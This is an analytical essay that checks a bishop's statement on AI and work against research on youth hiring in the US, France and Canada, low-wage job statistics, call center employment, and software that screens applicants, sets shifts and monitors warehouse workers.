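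Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation for the decline. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near people who know the job, so a firm whose experienced staff work from home may see less value in hiring beginners. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reported on research finding that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young workers. Peter Lambert and Yona Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), used online professional profiles and job postings and found that AI exposure explained much less once they took remote work into account.

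The Stanford team ran the same model on the payroll records and got the opposite result. By 2025, the share of juniors among new hires had fallen by about 1 percentage point for each standard deviation of AI exposure. With remote work in the model, the fall was about 1.5 points, and remote work no longer had a negative effect. The payroll study also defines "junior" by age, while the other study uses the seniority of the role. It isn't clear which data set is right. AI and remote work may not be separate causes, because firms that moved to remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later.

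Education has the largest effect on the estimate. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and the range then just includes zero. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If AI hurts young graduates because it can do what they learned in college, adjusting for education also removes part of the effect of AI. If instead demand for graduates fell for other reasons, or pandemic schooling left them less prepared, the smaller figure is the right one. The authors treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

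The earlier history also leaves room for doubt. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30. The authors argue that 13 of those points only reversed the earlier gain, and that the remaining 17 took exposed workers below their position in 2018 and 2019. A return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, when these workers were back where they had started, but the decline continued. This is good evidence that the pandemic doesn't explain the whole decline. It is weaker evidence against a slower change that began before ChatGPT and continued after it, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Morgan Frank and colleagues, reports deterioration of that kind.

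AI probably explains part of the gap. Interest rates or remote work alone would not easily explain the differences by age and by type of AI use. State data offer some further support, because young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. Those states may also have more of the technology firms that cut back after the pandemic, though the national pattern holds when the researchers exclude such firms.

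### Whether the pattern holds outside the sample

Compared with the whole economy, the sample of ADP's customers overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and wholesale trade, and underrepresents retail, hotels and restaurants, where many people find their first jobs. It also has a larger share of workers in AI-exposed occupations than national surveys do. The main results exclude part-time workers, but including them makes little difference.

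Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. In the payroll records, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell about 13 points behind those in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, they fell only about 2 points behind, which could be due to chance. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains some of the difference, but the unweighted gap is still less than 5 points.

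The payroll records and the survey disagree more in some industries than in others. They nearly match in professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. They conflict in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than unexposed ones. Office industries may have cut back on beginners while schools, hospitals and public agencies have not. This limits what a bishop can say about "young people" as a group, since an aspiring financial analyst and an aspiring school secretary may both want highly exposed jobs but face very different prospects.

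Other American studies also reach different conclusions. Several that use the Current Population Survey found no general decline in jobs exposed to AI, though that survey is too small to show much about young workers. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment rose where a state's industries were more exposed. But Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumé and job-posting data and found fewer people entering junior roles. L. C. Tucker of the Census Bureau found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries, and little sign that interest rates explained it. Tucker's work is especially useful because it uses government records rather than data on one company's customers, but those records identify a worker's industry, not their occupation. Other researchers found signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California, so firms may not always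 keep their existing staff.

### France

The closest foreign parallel is an October 2026 study by the Banque de France, the French central bank, and the business school HEC Paris. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) summarized it for the bank in *Generative AI*. The researchers combined government records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of how firms use AI. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). To rank the occupations, the researchers had a language model judge how well AI could do each task, taking account of the expertise, physical presence and human contact it requires.

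Researchers looked at permanent contracts in France, which give workers much more security than temporary ones. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) reported that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations include translators, journalists and financial analysts. The researchers estimated the decline in exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year.

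Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least, so the drop in hiring doesn't mean that 75,000 more young people are out of work each year. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer places to fill, so part of the drop may come from workers staying in their jobs. They may be staying because they fear they won't find other work, perhaps because of AI, but the hiring figures can't show that. Firms that reported heavy use of AI didn't differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

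The French result, which is based on national records, supports the American finding that the weakness is in hiring. But its 28% isn't directly comparable to the American 11%, because the French researchers counted new contracts and the Americans counted everyone employed. Hiring can fall a long way before the number of workers changes much.

France's national statistics office, Insee (2026), noted that employment in computer programming had declined over two years in both France and the United States while the industry's output was growing. The decline seemed to affect mostly young people entering the field. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, concludes that AI's net effect on employment is still uncertain. It also observes that young people's entry into work seems to be slowing, and warns that employers sometimes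 use AI as a pretext for layoffs they would have made anyway.

### Canada

Canada has a similar hiring problem, but researchers there are much less inclined to blame AI. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the Canadian youth labor market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to job losses. Longer spells of youth unemployment can now last almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023.

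In November 2026, Statistics Canada published a study that found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). This finding does not rule out a smaller effect in particular occupations.

An earlier study from the same agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), had similar results. It found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, and weaker for people without a bachelor's degree than for those with one, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The education result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI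 is driving the trend, since graduates usually do the more exposed work. Mehdi and Frenette also warned that it is hard to separate the effects of AI from other changes in the labor market.

Economists at TD Economics, part of a large Canadian bank, likewise attributed the weaker demand for labor more to the business cycle than to AI. They found that employment in the occupations most at risk from AI had held up better in Canada than in the United States, which may be why researchers in the two countries reach different conclusions.

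The evidence is mixed. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work relative to those in less exposed ones, while rates of losing or leaving jobs have stayed about equal. This is close to the American pattern, but the bank measures the change from 2019, so some of it may have happened before employers had ChatGPT.

The results are just as mixed outside North America and France. Bouke Klein Teeselink found that junior jobs exposed to AI declined in Britain. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on beginners' earnings or hours in Denmark. AI's effects may vary because countries differ in how easily firms can dismiss people and how quickly firms adopt the technology.

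Fabre is therefore right about the difference between age groups but too confident about the cause. Young workers in exposed American office jobs have lost ground while older colleagues have not, and AI has probably contributed. But he writes about "young people" in general, and the same payroll records show young people gaining jobs in less exposed occupations. The study also provides little evidence about a 19-year-old looking for work in a restaurant, whose difficulties have more to do with low-paid, insecure work.

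### What young people fear

Fabre adds that young people "experience the most anxiety about AI's impact on their work." He cites two polls, which don't support this claim equally well. The Harvard Youth Poll of December 2025 surveyed only young Americans, so it can show that they are worried but not that they worry more than older Americans do. Its headline finding, "mounting strain" in young people's finances, social lives and relationship with institutions, was also broader than AI.

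The comparison between generations must come from the Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026. Fabre's footnote gives its headline result, that seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs and that Generation Z is the most pessimistic. This is close to his claim, but it measures predictions about jobs in general, not anxiety about one's own work. A nurse, for example, may expect AI to eliminate many office jobs without fearing for her own job.

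Neither poll is evidence that AI has taken anyone's job. News reports or a friend's long search for work can frighten people, and their answers may reflect high rents or a slow economy as much as AI. Still, the lack of widespread job losses so far doesn't make the fear unreasonable, because young people are answering a question about the next several decades and the payroll records end in June 2026.

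Anxiety can also do harm, because a student who expects AI to eliminate entry-level jobs in a profession may choose a different degree or give up on training, whether or not the prediction comes true. Fabre therefore has good reason to ask his readers to listen to young people's fears, but measuring what has happened to their jobs is a separate task.

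## Low-wage workers: insecure jobs and exposure to AI

Fabre's figures on low pay, race and the cost of children reflect hardship that many Americans face, but they come from research on wages, job security, unemployment and public opinion, and none of them measures an effect of AI. Whether AI will affect low-paid jobs is a separate question, and the answer varies by occupation, for example between cooks and billing clerks.

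### The figures in the statement

| Figure in the statement | Whom it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the labor force is low-wage | Workers making $35,000 a year or less | Published January 2026 |
| 72% of them lack stable and secure jobs | Probably workers below 250% of the federal poverty line | Published January 2026 |
| More than half of them are people of color | Workers aged 25 to 54 earning under $16.02 an hour | 2023 |
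| Unemployment remains high for Black workers | Black people who have a job or are looking for one | June 2026 |
| More than 70% think having children is unaffordable | Americans of all incomes | August 2025 |

The first three figures describe three overlapping groups, but readers will assume they describe the same people, because Fabre introduces the 72% with "among them" and goes straight on to race.

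The quarter and the 72% both come from a research brief by Despard, Zhang and Roll (2026), *Employment stability and security of low-wage workers in the United States*. The quarter is everyone who makes $35,000 or less, and nearly half of these workers are between 35 and 64. But the survey behind the brief covers workers below 250% of the poverty line, which rises with household size. For a family of four in 2025, that limit was about $80,000. If the researchers applied it to household income, as is usual, the survey would include a warehouse worker who supports three people on $45,000, even though that worker earns too much to be in the quarter. It would leave out a clerk who makes $20,000 and has a well-paid husband, although she is part of the quarter.

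Neither Fabre nor the brief's summary defines a stable and secure job. The summary mentions temporary work, gig work and unstable income, so the 72% probably combines several conditions. Combined measures can easily produce high numbers. American Compass, a conservative think tank, counted a job as insecure if it failed any one of several tests. One was paid time off, which 61% of workers had, and another was confidence in estimating the next year's earnings, which 85% had. *Do 60 percent of American workers have insecure jobs*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, objects to the second test because being able to estimate earnings isn't the same as having steady pay.

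The 72% also needs a comparison with workers in general. In a survey of more than 18,000 US workers, four in ten had jobs that met basic standards of quality, so about 60% did not, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Landmark study shows less than half of U.S. workers have a quality job* (2025). Fabre's source used different standards, but low-wage workers may be closer to the average than the 72% alone suggests.

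Fabre cites WorkRise's *Segregation in the Low-Wage Workforce* (2024) on the racial makeup of low-wage work. WorkRise defines low-wage workers as those earning less than two-thirds of the median hourly wage, and finds about 23.5 million of them, or one in five workers, not one in four. People of color made up 20% of this group in 1971 and are now a slight majority, with white workers at 46%. BenefitsPRO's *Minorities, women more likely to be among low-wage workers* (2023) reports an earlier WorkRise analysis that did find a quarter of workers to be low-wage, using a threshold of $17 an hour, or about $35,000 a year for full-time work.

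The majority depends on how researchers define low-wage work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Women and Black and Hispanic workers are disproportionately represented* found that 51.4% of the lowest-paid fifth of earners in 2022 were white. An older Brookings analysis, *To lift the American economy, we need to understand the workers*, classed 44% of all workers as low-wage and found that 52% of them were white. Black and Hispanic workers are overrepresented regardless of the definition, and Fabre would have had stronger evidence for that claim. In the Economic Policy Institute's figures, Black workers are 12.9% of the workforce and 16.9% of the lowest-paid fifth, while Hispanic workers are 18.6% of the workforce and 24.7% of that fifth.

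His source also leaves out everyone under 25, since Odumosu and Kroeger (2024) studied only workers aged 25 to 54 (technical appendix). This age range is common in labor economics, but it is awkward for a statement that puts young people first, because many people under 25 work in restaurants and shops.

### Black unemployment and slow hiring

Fabre's claim was true when he made it and still is. In June 2026, the month his source covers, unemployment was 6.6% among Black workers, 5.2% among Latino workers, 3.9% among Asian workers and 3.6% among white workers (New York Amsterdam News, *Black workers face tough labor market amidst steady job report*, 2026). The Black rate had been 7.3% in April, according to the Joint Center. It fell over the summer, then rose a percentage point in September (Marketplace, *The labor market might be OK, but there are signs of stress*, 2026). By October it was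 back at 6.6%, compared with 3.7% for white workers (Carrillo, *Black workers still feel strains despite October's hiring gains*, 2026).

The gap between Black and white workers long predates generative AI, and some of the recent pressure on Black workers has other causes. Jessica Fulton of the Joint Center told KTVZ, an Oregon television station, that federal job cuts could explain part of that pressure, because Black Americans are more likely to work for the federal government.

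Fabre's point about slow hiring has also held up. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the Labor Department lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, but only because about 178,000 people left the workforce (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Wages had risen 3% in a year and prices 3.7%, so an hour's average pay bought slightly less than a year earlier.

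The November losses were concentrated in industries with many low-paid workers. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and retail 6,000, according to Rainey. Language models can do little of the work in a hotel or a kitchen, so AI is an unlikely explanation for most of these losses. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation. Investment in AI even helped manufacturing, which gained 13,000 jobs.

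### The cost of children

Fabre's last figure in this group measures opinion about the cost of raising children, not the circumstances of low-wage workers. *2025 American Family Survey* (Karpowitz and Pope, 2025) asked people whether they agreed that this cost "is affordable for most people." The share who disagreed rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in 2025. Respondents were judging most people's situation rather than their own, so people of any income, with or without children, could disagree.

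Richer people were slightly more likely to disagree. About 70% of people in households with incomes under $40,000 disagreed, compared with 74% in those above $80,000, according to the American Family Survey's *The Cost of Raising Kids* (2025). Party made a larger difference, with 82% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans disagreeing.

Karpowitz and Pope found no single cause for the 13-point jump. They doubt that inflation explains all of it, because the concern began to grow before prices did. They also show that between 2024 and 2025, after the presidency changed hands, worry about inflation fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. Some of the jump in concern about children could be similarly political. Still, people do act on the worry. Half of the youngest respondents said that lack of money had limited the number of children they had or planned to have, compared with 31% of the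 oldest. This figure would have supported Fabre's point better than the one he chose, because it is about people's own lives and singles out the young.

### Which low-paid jobs AI can reach

Exposure to generative AI tends to be higher in better-paid work because the technology processes and produces text, images and other data. An accountant spends most of the day reading, calculating and writing, while a dishwasher does almost none of this. The occupations with the most low-wage workers are closer to dishwashing. WorkRise found that 62.5% of workers in food preparation and serving earn low wages, as do about half of those in personal care and in building and grounds maintenance. Most of these jobs have to be done in person and by hand, but employers can still use AI software to schedule and monitor the people who do them.

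Some low-paid jobs are exposed to AI because they consist mainly of handling information. Call center agents answer questions from a script or a database. Clerks enter data, file forms, send bills and book appointments. Cashiers are a borderline case. Software can total a purchase and take payment, but self-checkout machines did that long before language models, and stores still need staff to check ages, fix errors and deter theft.

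Most of the effect on clerks may be still to come. A Brookings review of research on AI and jobs notes that several clerical occupations rank high in exposure to AI but low in actual use of it. Employers may be slow to adopt AI, in which case job losses could come quickly once they do. Or they may have found that the work involves more exceptions and phone calls than a list of tasks suggests. Exposure scores can't show which explanation is right.

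### What has happened in call centers

Call centers are the best place to look for an effect of AI on lower-paid work, because companies began using chatbots for customer service early. In October 2026, worldwide call center headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest drop was the steepest.

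A fall of about 5% in almost three years is modest, and the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. But Revelio Labs found that call center employment in middle-income countries, which used to rise and fall with other office and administrative work, stalled or shrank after ChatGPT came out while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slowdown in those countries would have affected both. Companies also say they want to use AI to save money. TP, one of the largest call center operators, is aiming for annual savings of €150 million to €170 million from a program that combines AI with other cost cuts.

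Revelio Labs also tracked call center workers in middle-income countries. Of those who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures leave out anyone who became unemployed or stopped working. They also provide little direct evidence about Americans, who have different job options.

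The Philippines is a counterexample. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), although the article raises concerns about entry-level opportunities. Fortune (2026) reported a possible reason from the economist Emma Harrington, who suggested that AI may be making labor easier to trade across borders, much as automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5% a decade ago. If a company in Ohio can more easily serve its customers from Manila, the Philippines may gain jobs that call center workers in Ohio lose.

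The effect of AI on call center jobs depends largely on whether cheaper service leads people to call more often. When a product gets cheaper, people sometimes buy so much more of it that employment in the industry grows. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this won't happen with customer service because the number of calls is more or less fixed. People rarely call their bank unless they need to. According to the essay, a human agent costs $2 to $10 per call and an AI agent will cost pennies, so companies have a strong reason to switch. The essay also notes that some companies dismissed their agents and rehired them soon afterward, and that customers strongly prefer to deal with people. That preference may slow the change, but long waits on hold can often lead customers to give up on reaching a person.

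### Who can recover from losing a job

Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre tried to measure how well workers could cope with losing their jobs, which exposure scores don't show. They call this ability adaptive capacity. Their index, in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of the US workforce. According to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, it draws on workers' savings, their age, the density of the local labor market and how well their skills transfer to other jobs. Savings let people wait for a suitable job instead of taking the first one. Younger workers have longer to benefit from retraining, and a dense local labor market gives workers more places to apply.

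Manning and Aguirre found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be better able to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million, or 71%, are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million workers, 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations that combine high exposure with low capacity. Most of them do clerical and administrative work. About 86% of these workers are women, and the group is more common in smaller cities and college towns, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university.

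These 6.1 million workers best fit the headline about low-wage workers and AI. But even if all of them earned low wages, they would make up only about a sixth of the group Fabre describes, which is a quarter of the labor force.

Suppose a 23-year-old software graduate and a 55-year-old insurance clerk lose their jobs in the same month, and AI could do the same share of both jobs. A retraining course costs each of them $20,000 in fees and lost pay and then raises their salary by $2,000 a year, so it pays for itself after ten years, when the graduate is 33 and the clerk is 65. The graduate can also move to another city fairly cheaply, and many industries need people who can program. The clerk may own a house in a town with two large employers, and much of what she knows may be how one company processes its claims. She probably has more savings than he does but less time to replace what she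 spends.

The graduate may still be more likely to be out of work, though the clerk would suffer more if she lost her job. So far, the payroll records that Fabre cites show a decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations but not among their older colleagues. The retraining Fabre asks for suits the graduate much better than the clerk, who might benefit more from support until she retires.

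The index scores occupations, not individuals, so it doesn't account for clerks who have rich spouses or rare skills. Manning and Aguirre also stress that it doesn't predict who will lose a job. The Brookings review is optimistic on one point: clerical work isn't concentrated in particular places, so displaced clerks might find other jobs nearby. That was harder in factory towns hit by Chinese imports, where many of the jobs disappeared together. But being spread out helps only if other local employers are hiring. If offices across the country need fewer clerks at once, clerical jobs may be no easier to find in Denver than in a small town.

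### Whether AI will hurt or help low-paid workers

The main argument that low-wage workers face the greater risk is that they can absorb little loss of income. Half of the lowest-income respondents in Karpowitz and Pope's survey had been through an economic crisis in the past year, such as going hungry, leaving bills unpaid or going without medical care. People in that position can't afford even a few weeks between jobs. AI could also hurt them indirectly if office workers lose their jobs and look for work in shops and restaurants, because the people already working there would face more competition and have less power to ask for a raise.

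Low-paid workers also tend to have less say over how they do their jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the research, argues that exposure scores overpredict job losses where workers control how their work is done, because those workers can keep the tasks they want. A lawyer can decide which parts of a case to hand to a machine, but a call center agent usually can't. This protection is therefore weakest for low-paid workers, who need it most.

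So far, there is little sign that AI has harmed workers in general. The Brookings review calls the evidence inconclusive and considers it premature to claim that particular groups of workers have been harmed. It cites a 2025 study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. This is reassuring about the past few years but is a weaker guide to the next few, because AI is improving quickly and many employers have barely begun to use it.

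AI may also help low-paid workers as customers. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or a tutor can now get some of the same help from a chatbot for little or nothing. But AI does much less to lower rent or child care costs, which take up far more of a poor family's budget.

Workers may also gain on the job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2023) that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14% on average. Novices benefited most, because the assistant suggested the kinds of answers that experienced agents gave. This could open better jobs to people without much training, but it could also lower the value of experience. An employer whose agents each handle 14% more calls can also answer the same number with about 12% fewer people. Higher productivity doesn't guarantee a better job. The Brookings review cites a 2025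 study by Wei Jiang and colleagues that linked exposure to AI with longer hours and less satisfied employees.

The strongest argument for optimism is the demand for work that AI can't do. According to Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the economy to add 5.2 million jobs between 2024 and 2034, with many openings in health care and social assistance as the population ages, but expects customer service jobs to decline. If AI makes the rest of the economy richer, people may spend more on care, and employers may have to compete for care workers.

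WorkRise found that personal care and health care support have both greatly increased their share of US jobs since 1971, but in 2023 the typical child care worker still earned only $12.71 an hour. WorkRise attributes this partly to the fact that the people who need the most care, such as families with small children and people who are old or disabled, often have little money to spend on it. Rising demand may therefore create plenty of jobs that still pay poorly. A clerk who retrains as a home health aide will probably find work, but the typical aide earned $17.40 an hour in 2023, just above WorkRise's line for low pay.

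## Software that hires, schedules and monitors workers

Software may decide who gets hired to lift boxes or bathe patients, when they work and how fast, even though language models can't do those jobs themselves. Fabre lists surveillance, de-skilling, rigid tasks and reduced agency among the risks of AI. All four can affect people who keep their jobs, and researchers have been measuring these effects for years.

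Two terms cover most of this software. An automated decision system makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, such as whether to interview them. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Much of this software is simpler and older than ChatGPT, so some of the harms Fabre attributes to AI come from timers, sales forecasts and fixed rules.

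### How software screens job applications

A screening system starts with a job posting and an application, usually a résumé and answers to set questions. The software splits the résumé into fields such as skills, employers and dates. It removes anyone who gave a disqualifying answer, for example that they can't work weekends. It then compares the remaining applicants with the posting, or with people the employer hired before, and gives each a score. The recruiter sees a ranked list and usually starts at the top.

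Workday sells several hiring features, and more than 11,500 organizations use its software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of court filings, describes three of these features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the opening, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to reconsider. Each customer decides whether to switch them on.

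Errors can occur at every step. The software may misread an unusual résumé layout, or a disqualifying question may exclude people who could do the job. In *Hidden Workers* (2021), a study by Harvard Business School and Accenture, 88% of employers said their systems screened out qualified, highly skilled candidates who didn't match the exact criteria. A system that learns from past hires can also copy past prejudice. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's."

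The ranking can exclude applicants even if the software never rejects anyone. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 40 applications, the person ranked 41st has no chance. Beginners are especially likely to rank too low to be read, because a short résumé gives the software little to match.

### How software sets shifts and quotas

Scheduling software uses past sales, expected deliveries, the weather, the labor budget and each worker's availability to forecast how many people a store or warehouse will need in each part of the day and to assign shifts to match. The schedule changes when the forecast does. Software designed only to keep labor costs low won't account for a worker's need for steady hours.

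Quota software usually gets its data from a handheld scanner, which records each item, the time, and who handled it. The software divides items by hours to get the worker's rate, compares the rate with a target, and adds up the gaps between scans. It then lists anyone who is below the target or has too many gaps. A manager may talk to them, or the software may draft a warning.

Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented example. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors, though the company said supervisors could override them. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in a little over a year. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, later reported that scanners in the company's French warehouses flagged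 pauses of more than ten minutes, pauses of one to ten minutes, and items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which might mean the worker was rushing. The CNIL fined Amazon's French logistics business in December 2023.

The scanner's main weakness is that it records a pause but not the reason for it. The target can also be unfair, because some companies compare workers with each other instead of with a fixed standard. If a warehouse flags the slowest 5% of its 1,000 workers each week, it flags 50 people however fast everyone works, and those who speed up to avoid being flagged make the target harder for the rest.

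### One shift under a quota

Suppose a picker named Dana has a target of 120 items an hour, or one every 30 seconds. Her scanner shows her which aisle to go to, which shelf to reach for and how many seconds she has. She doesn't need to know where anything is, so a new employee can replace her within days. This de-skilling gives her less bargaining power over her pay.

In the morning, a pallet blocks a warehouse picker's aisle for six minutes. Later she spends ten minutes going to the toilet at the other end of the building. After lunch a label printer jams and she waits 12 minutes for someone to fix it. By the end of the shift she has picked 1,040 items in nine hours, about 116 an hour, and the software flags her as too slow.

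The software's calculation includes 28 minutes when Dana couldn't pick anything. Without them, she worked at about 122 items an hour, above the target. A supervisor who saw the pallet would know this. But the list the supervisor gets may have 30 other names on it, and the scanner's record doesn't show the pallet or the printer. So Dana learns to skip water in the morning and to run when an aisle is clear.

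That evening the scheduling software lowers its forecast for Thursday and cuts her shift from ten hours to six. At $20 an hour she loses $80, and she has already paid for child care. Nobody has disciplined her or changed her hourly wage, so a law that covers only firings and pay rates would not apply to most of what happened to her that day.

### How common these systems are

In *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), Anna Milanez, Annikka Lemmens and Carla Ruggiu reported on an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries. They found that 90% of American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries surveyed and 40% in Japan. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, such as unclear accountability, difficulty following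 the software's logic, or too little protection for workers' health.

The 90% includes any firm that uses even one tool, which could be software that tracks working hours, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten American workers have a day like Dana's. The researchers also asked managers, not the people they manage. In a 2024 survey of American workers by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, roughly two-thirds said their employer monitored them electronically in some way.

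### Effects on injuries, stress, pay and turnover

In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labor committee, then led by Bernie Sanders, published an investigation of injuries at Amazon. They calculated that its warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. They also described internal Amazon research that linked speed to injuries, and said the company had declined to adopt some changes its own staff proposed. Amazon called the report misleading and said the internal research was flawed. Companies differ in how carefully they record injuries, so comparing Amazon with other firms can't show how much of the difference comes from quotas.

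Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 states for *Pain Points* (2023). Of these workers, 41% reported being injured on the job, and 69% reported taking unpaid time off in the past month because of pain or exhaustion. The researchers recruited people online, and injured workers may have been more willing to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

Comparing warehouses before and after a change gives better evidence on causes. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, does this for Amazon's robots, which bring shelves to the workers. Severe injuries fell by about 40% in warehouses with robots, while less severe injuries rose by 77%. With the robots, workers did much less walking and heavy lifting, but they also reported higher targets and more repetitive movements. This suggests that technology can make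 a job safer, but that a faster pace can cancel part of the benefit.

Monitoring on its own seems to do little for performance. A 2023 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. On average, electronically monitored workers performed no better than others and were slightly more stressed. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was less invasive and employers were open about it. These averages cover very different uses, though, and an employer who wants to prevent theft or crashes may have good reason to expect more benefit.

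Studies of truck drivers show that the effects of monitoring depend heavily on what employers do with the data. In a study from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, published in 2017, Jennifer Bell and colleagues tested cameras and sensors in commercial vehicles. Warning lights in the cab made no significant difference on their own, but risky driving fell when supervisors also used the videos to coach drivers. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in 2021 that a federal requirement for electronic logs made truckers obey the limits on driving hours but didn't reduce accidents. Speeding and other unsafe driving increased, probably because drivers tried to cover the same distance in less time, a temptation that warehouse quotas also create.

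Unstable schedules are bad for health as well as income. For a 2019 study, Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at large retail and food companies. Those with last-minute changes and canceled shifts slept worse and were more distressed, and both problems were more strongly associated with schedules than with wages. In later work with Joshua Choper, they found that such workers were also more likely to leave their jobs. The New York Times calculated in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 percent a year, though strict quotas were only one possible reason.

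There is less evidence on pay, and most of it comes from gig work, where software can set a separate price for each job. Reuben Binns and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023, most of these drivers earned less per hour, and its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Retail and warehouse workers have fixed hourly wages, so software affects their income mainly through the hours it assigns.

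The same scheduling tools can help workers if a company uses them for different goals. In an experiment at 28 Gap clothing stores, Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues gave some stores steadier shifts, extra staff at busy times, and an app that let workers swap shifts without a manager. Sales rose 7% in those stores and productivity rose 5%, according to *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (2018). The researchers found that headquarters caused much of the instability in schedules by changing deliveries and promotions late. The result weakens the argument that stores must choose between fair schedules and profits, although Gap is only one company and selling clothes benefits from experienced staff more than some jobs do.

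### Whether hiring software discriminates

Researchers usually test for bias by sending a system résumés that differ only in the name. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this with three language models that can search and rank documents, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), they reported that the models favored names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%, and that names associated with Black men did worst.

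A larger test found a different pattern for women. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five commercial language models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, but Black men still got lower ones. The differences would change someone's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. These effects look much smaller than the 85% figure, partly because the two studies measure different things. A model can score one group higher almost every time by a tiny margin, and whether that margin affects who gets the job depends on how far down the ranking the recruiter reads.

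Neither study tested a complete product that an employer was using, and companies have since replaced the models. The results show that bias is likely enough to justify testing, but they can't show how biased a given employer's system is today.

People discriminate too. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. Software that discriminated slightly less would be an improvement. But a flaw in widely used software can shut the same person out of hundreds of employers at once, which a prejudiced manager at one store cannot do.

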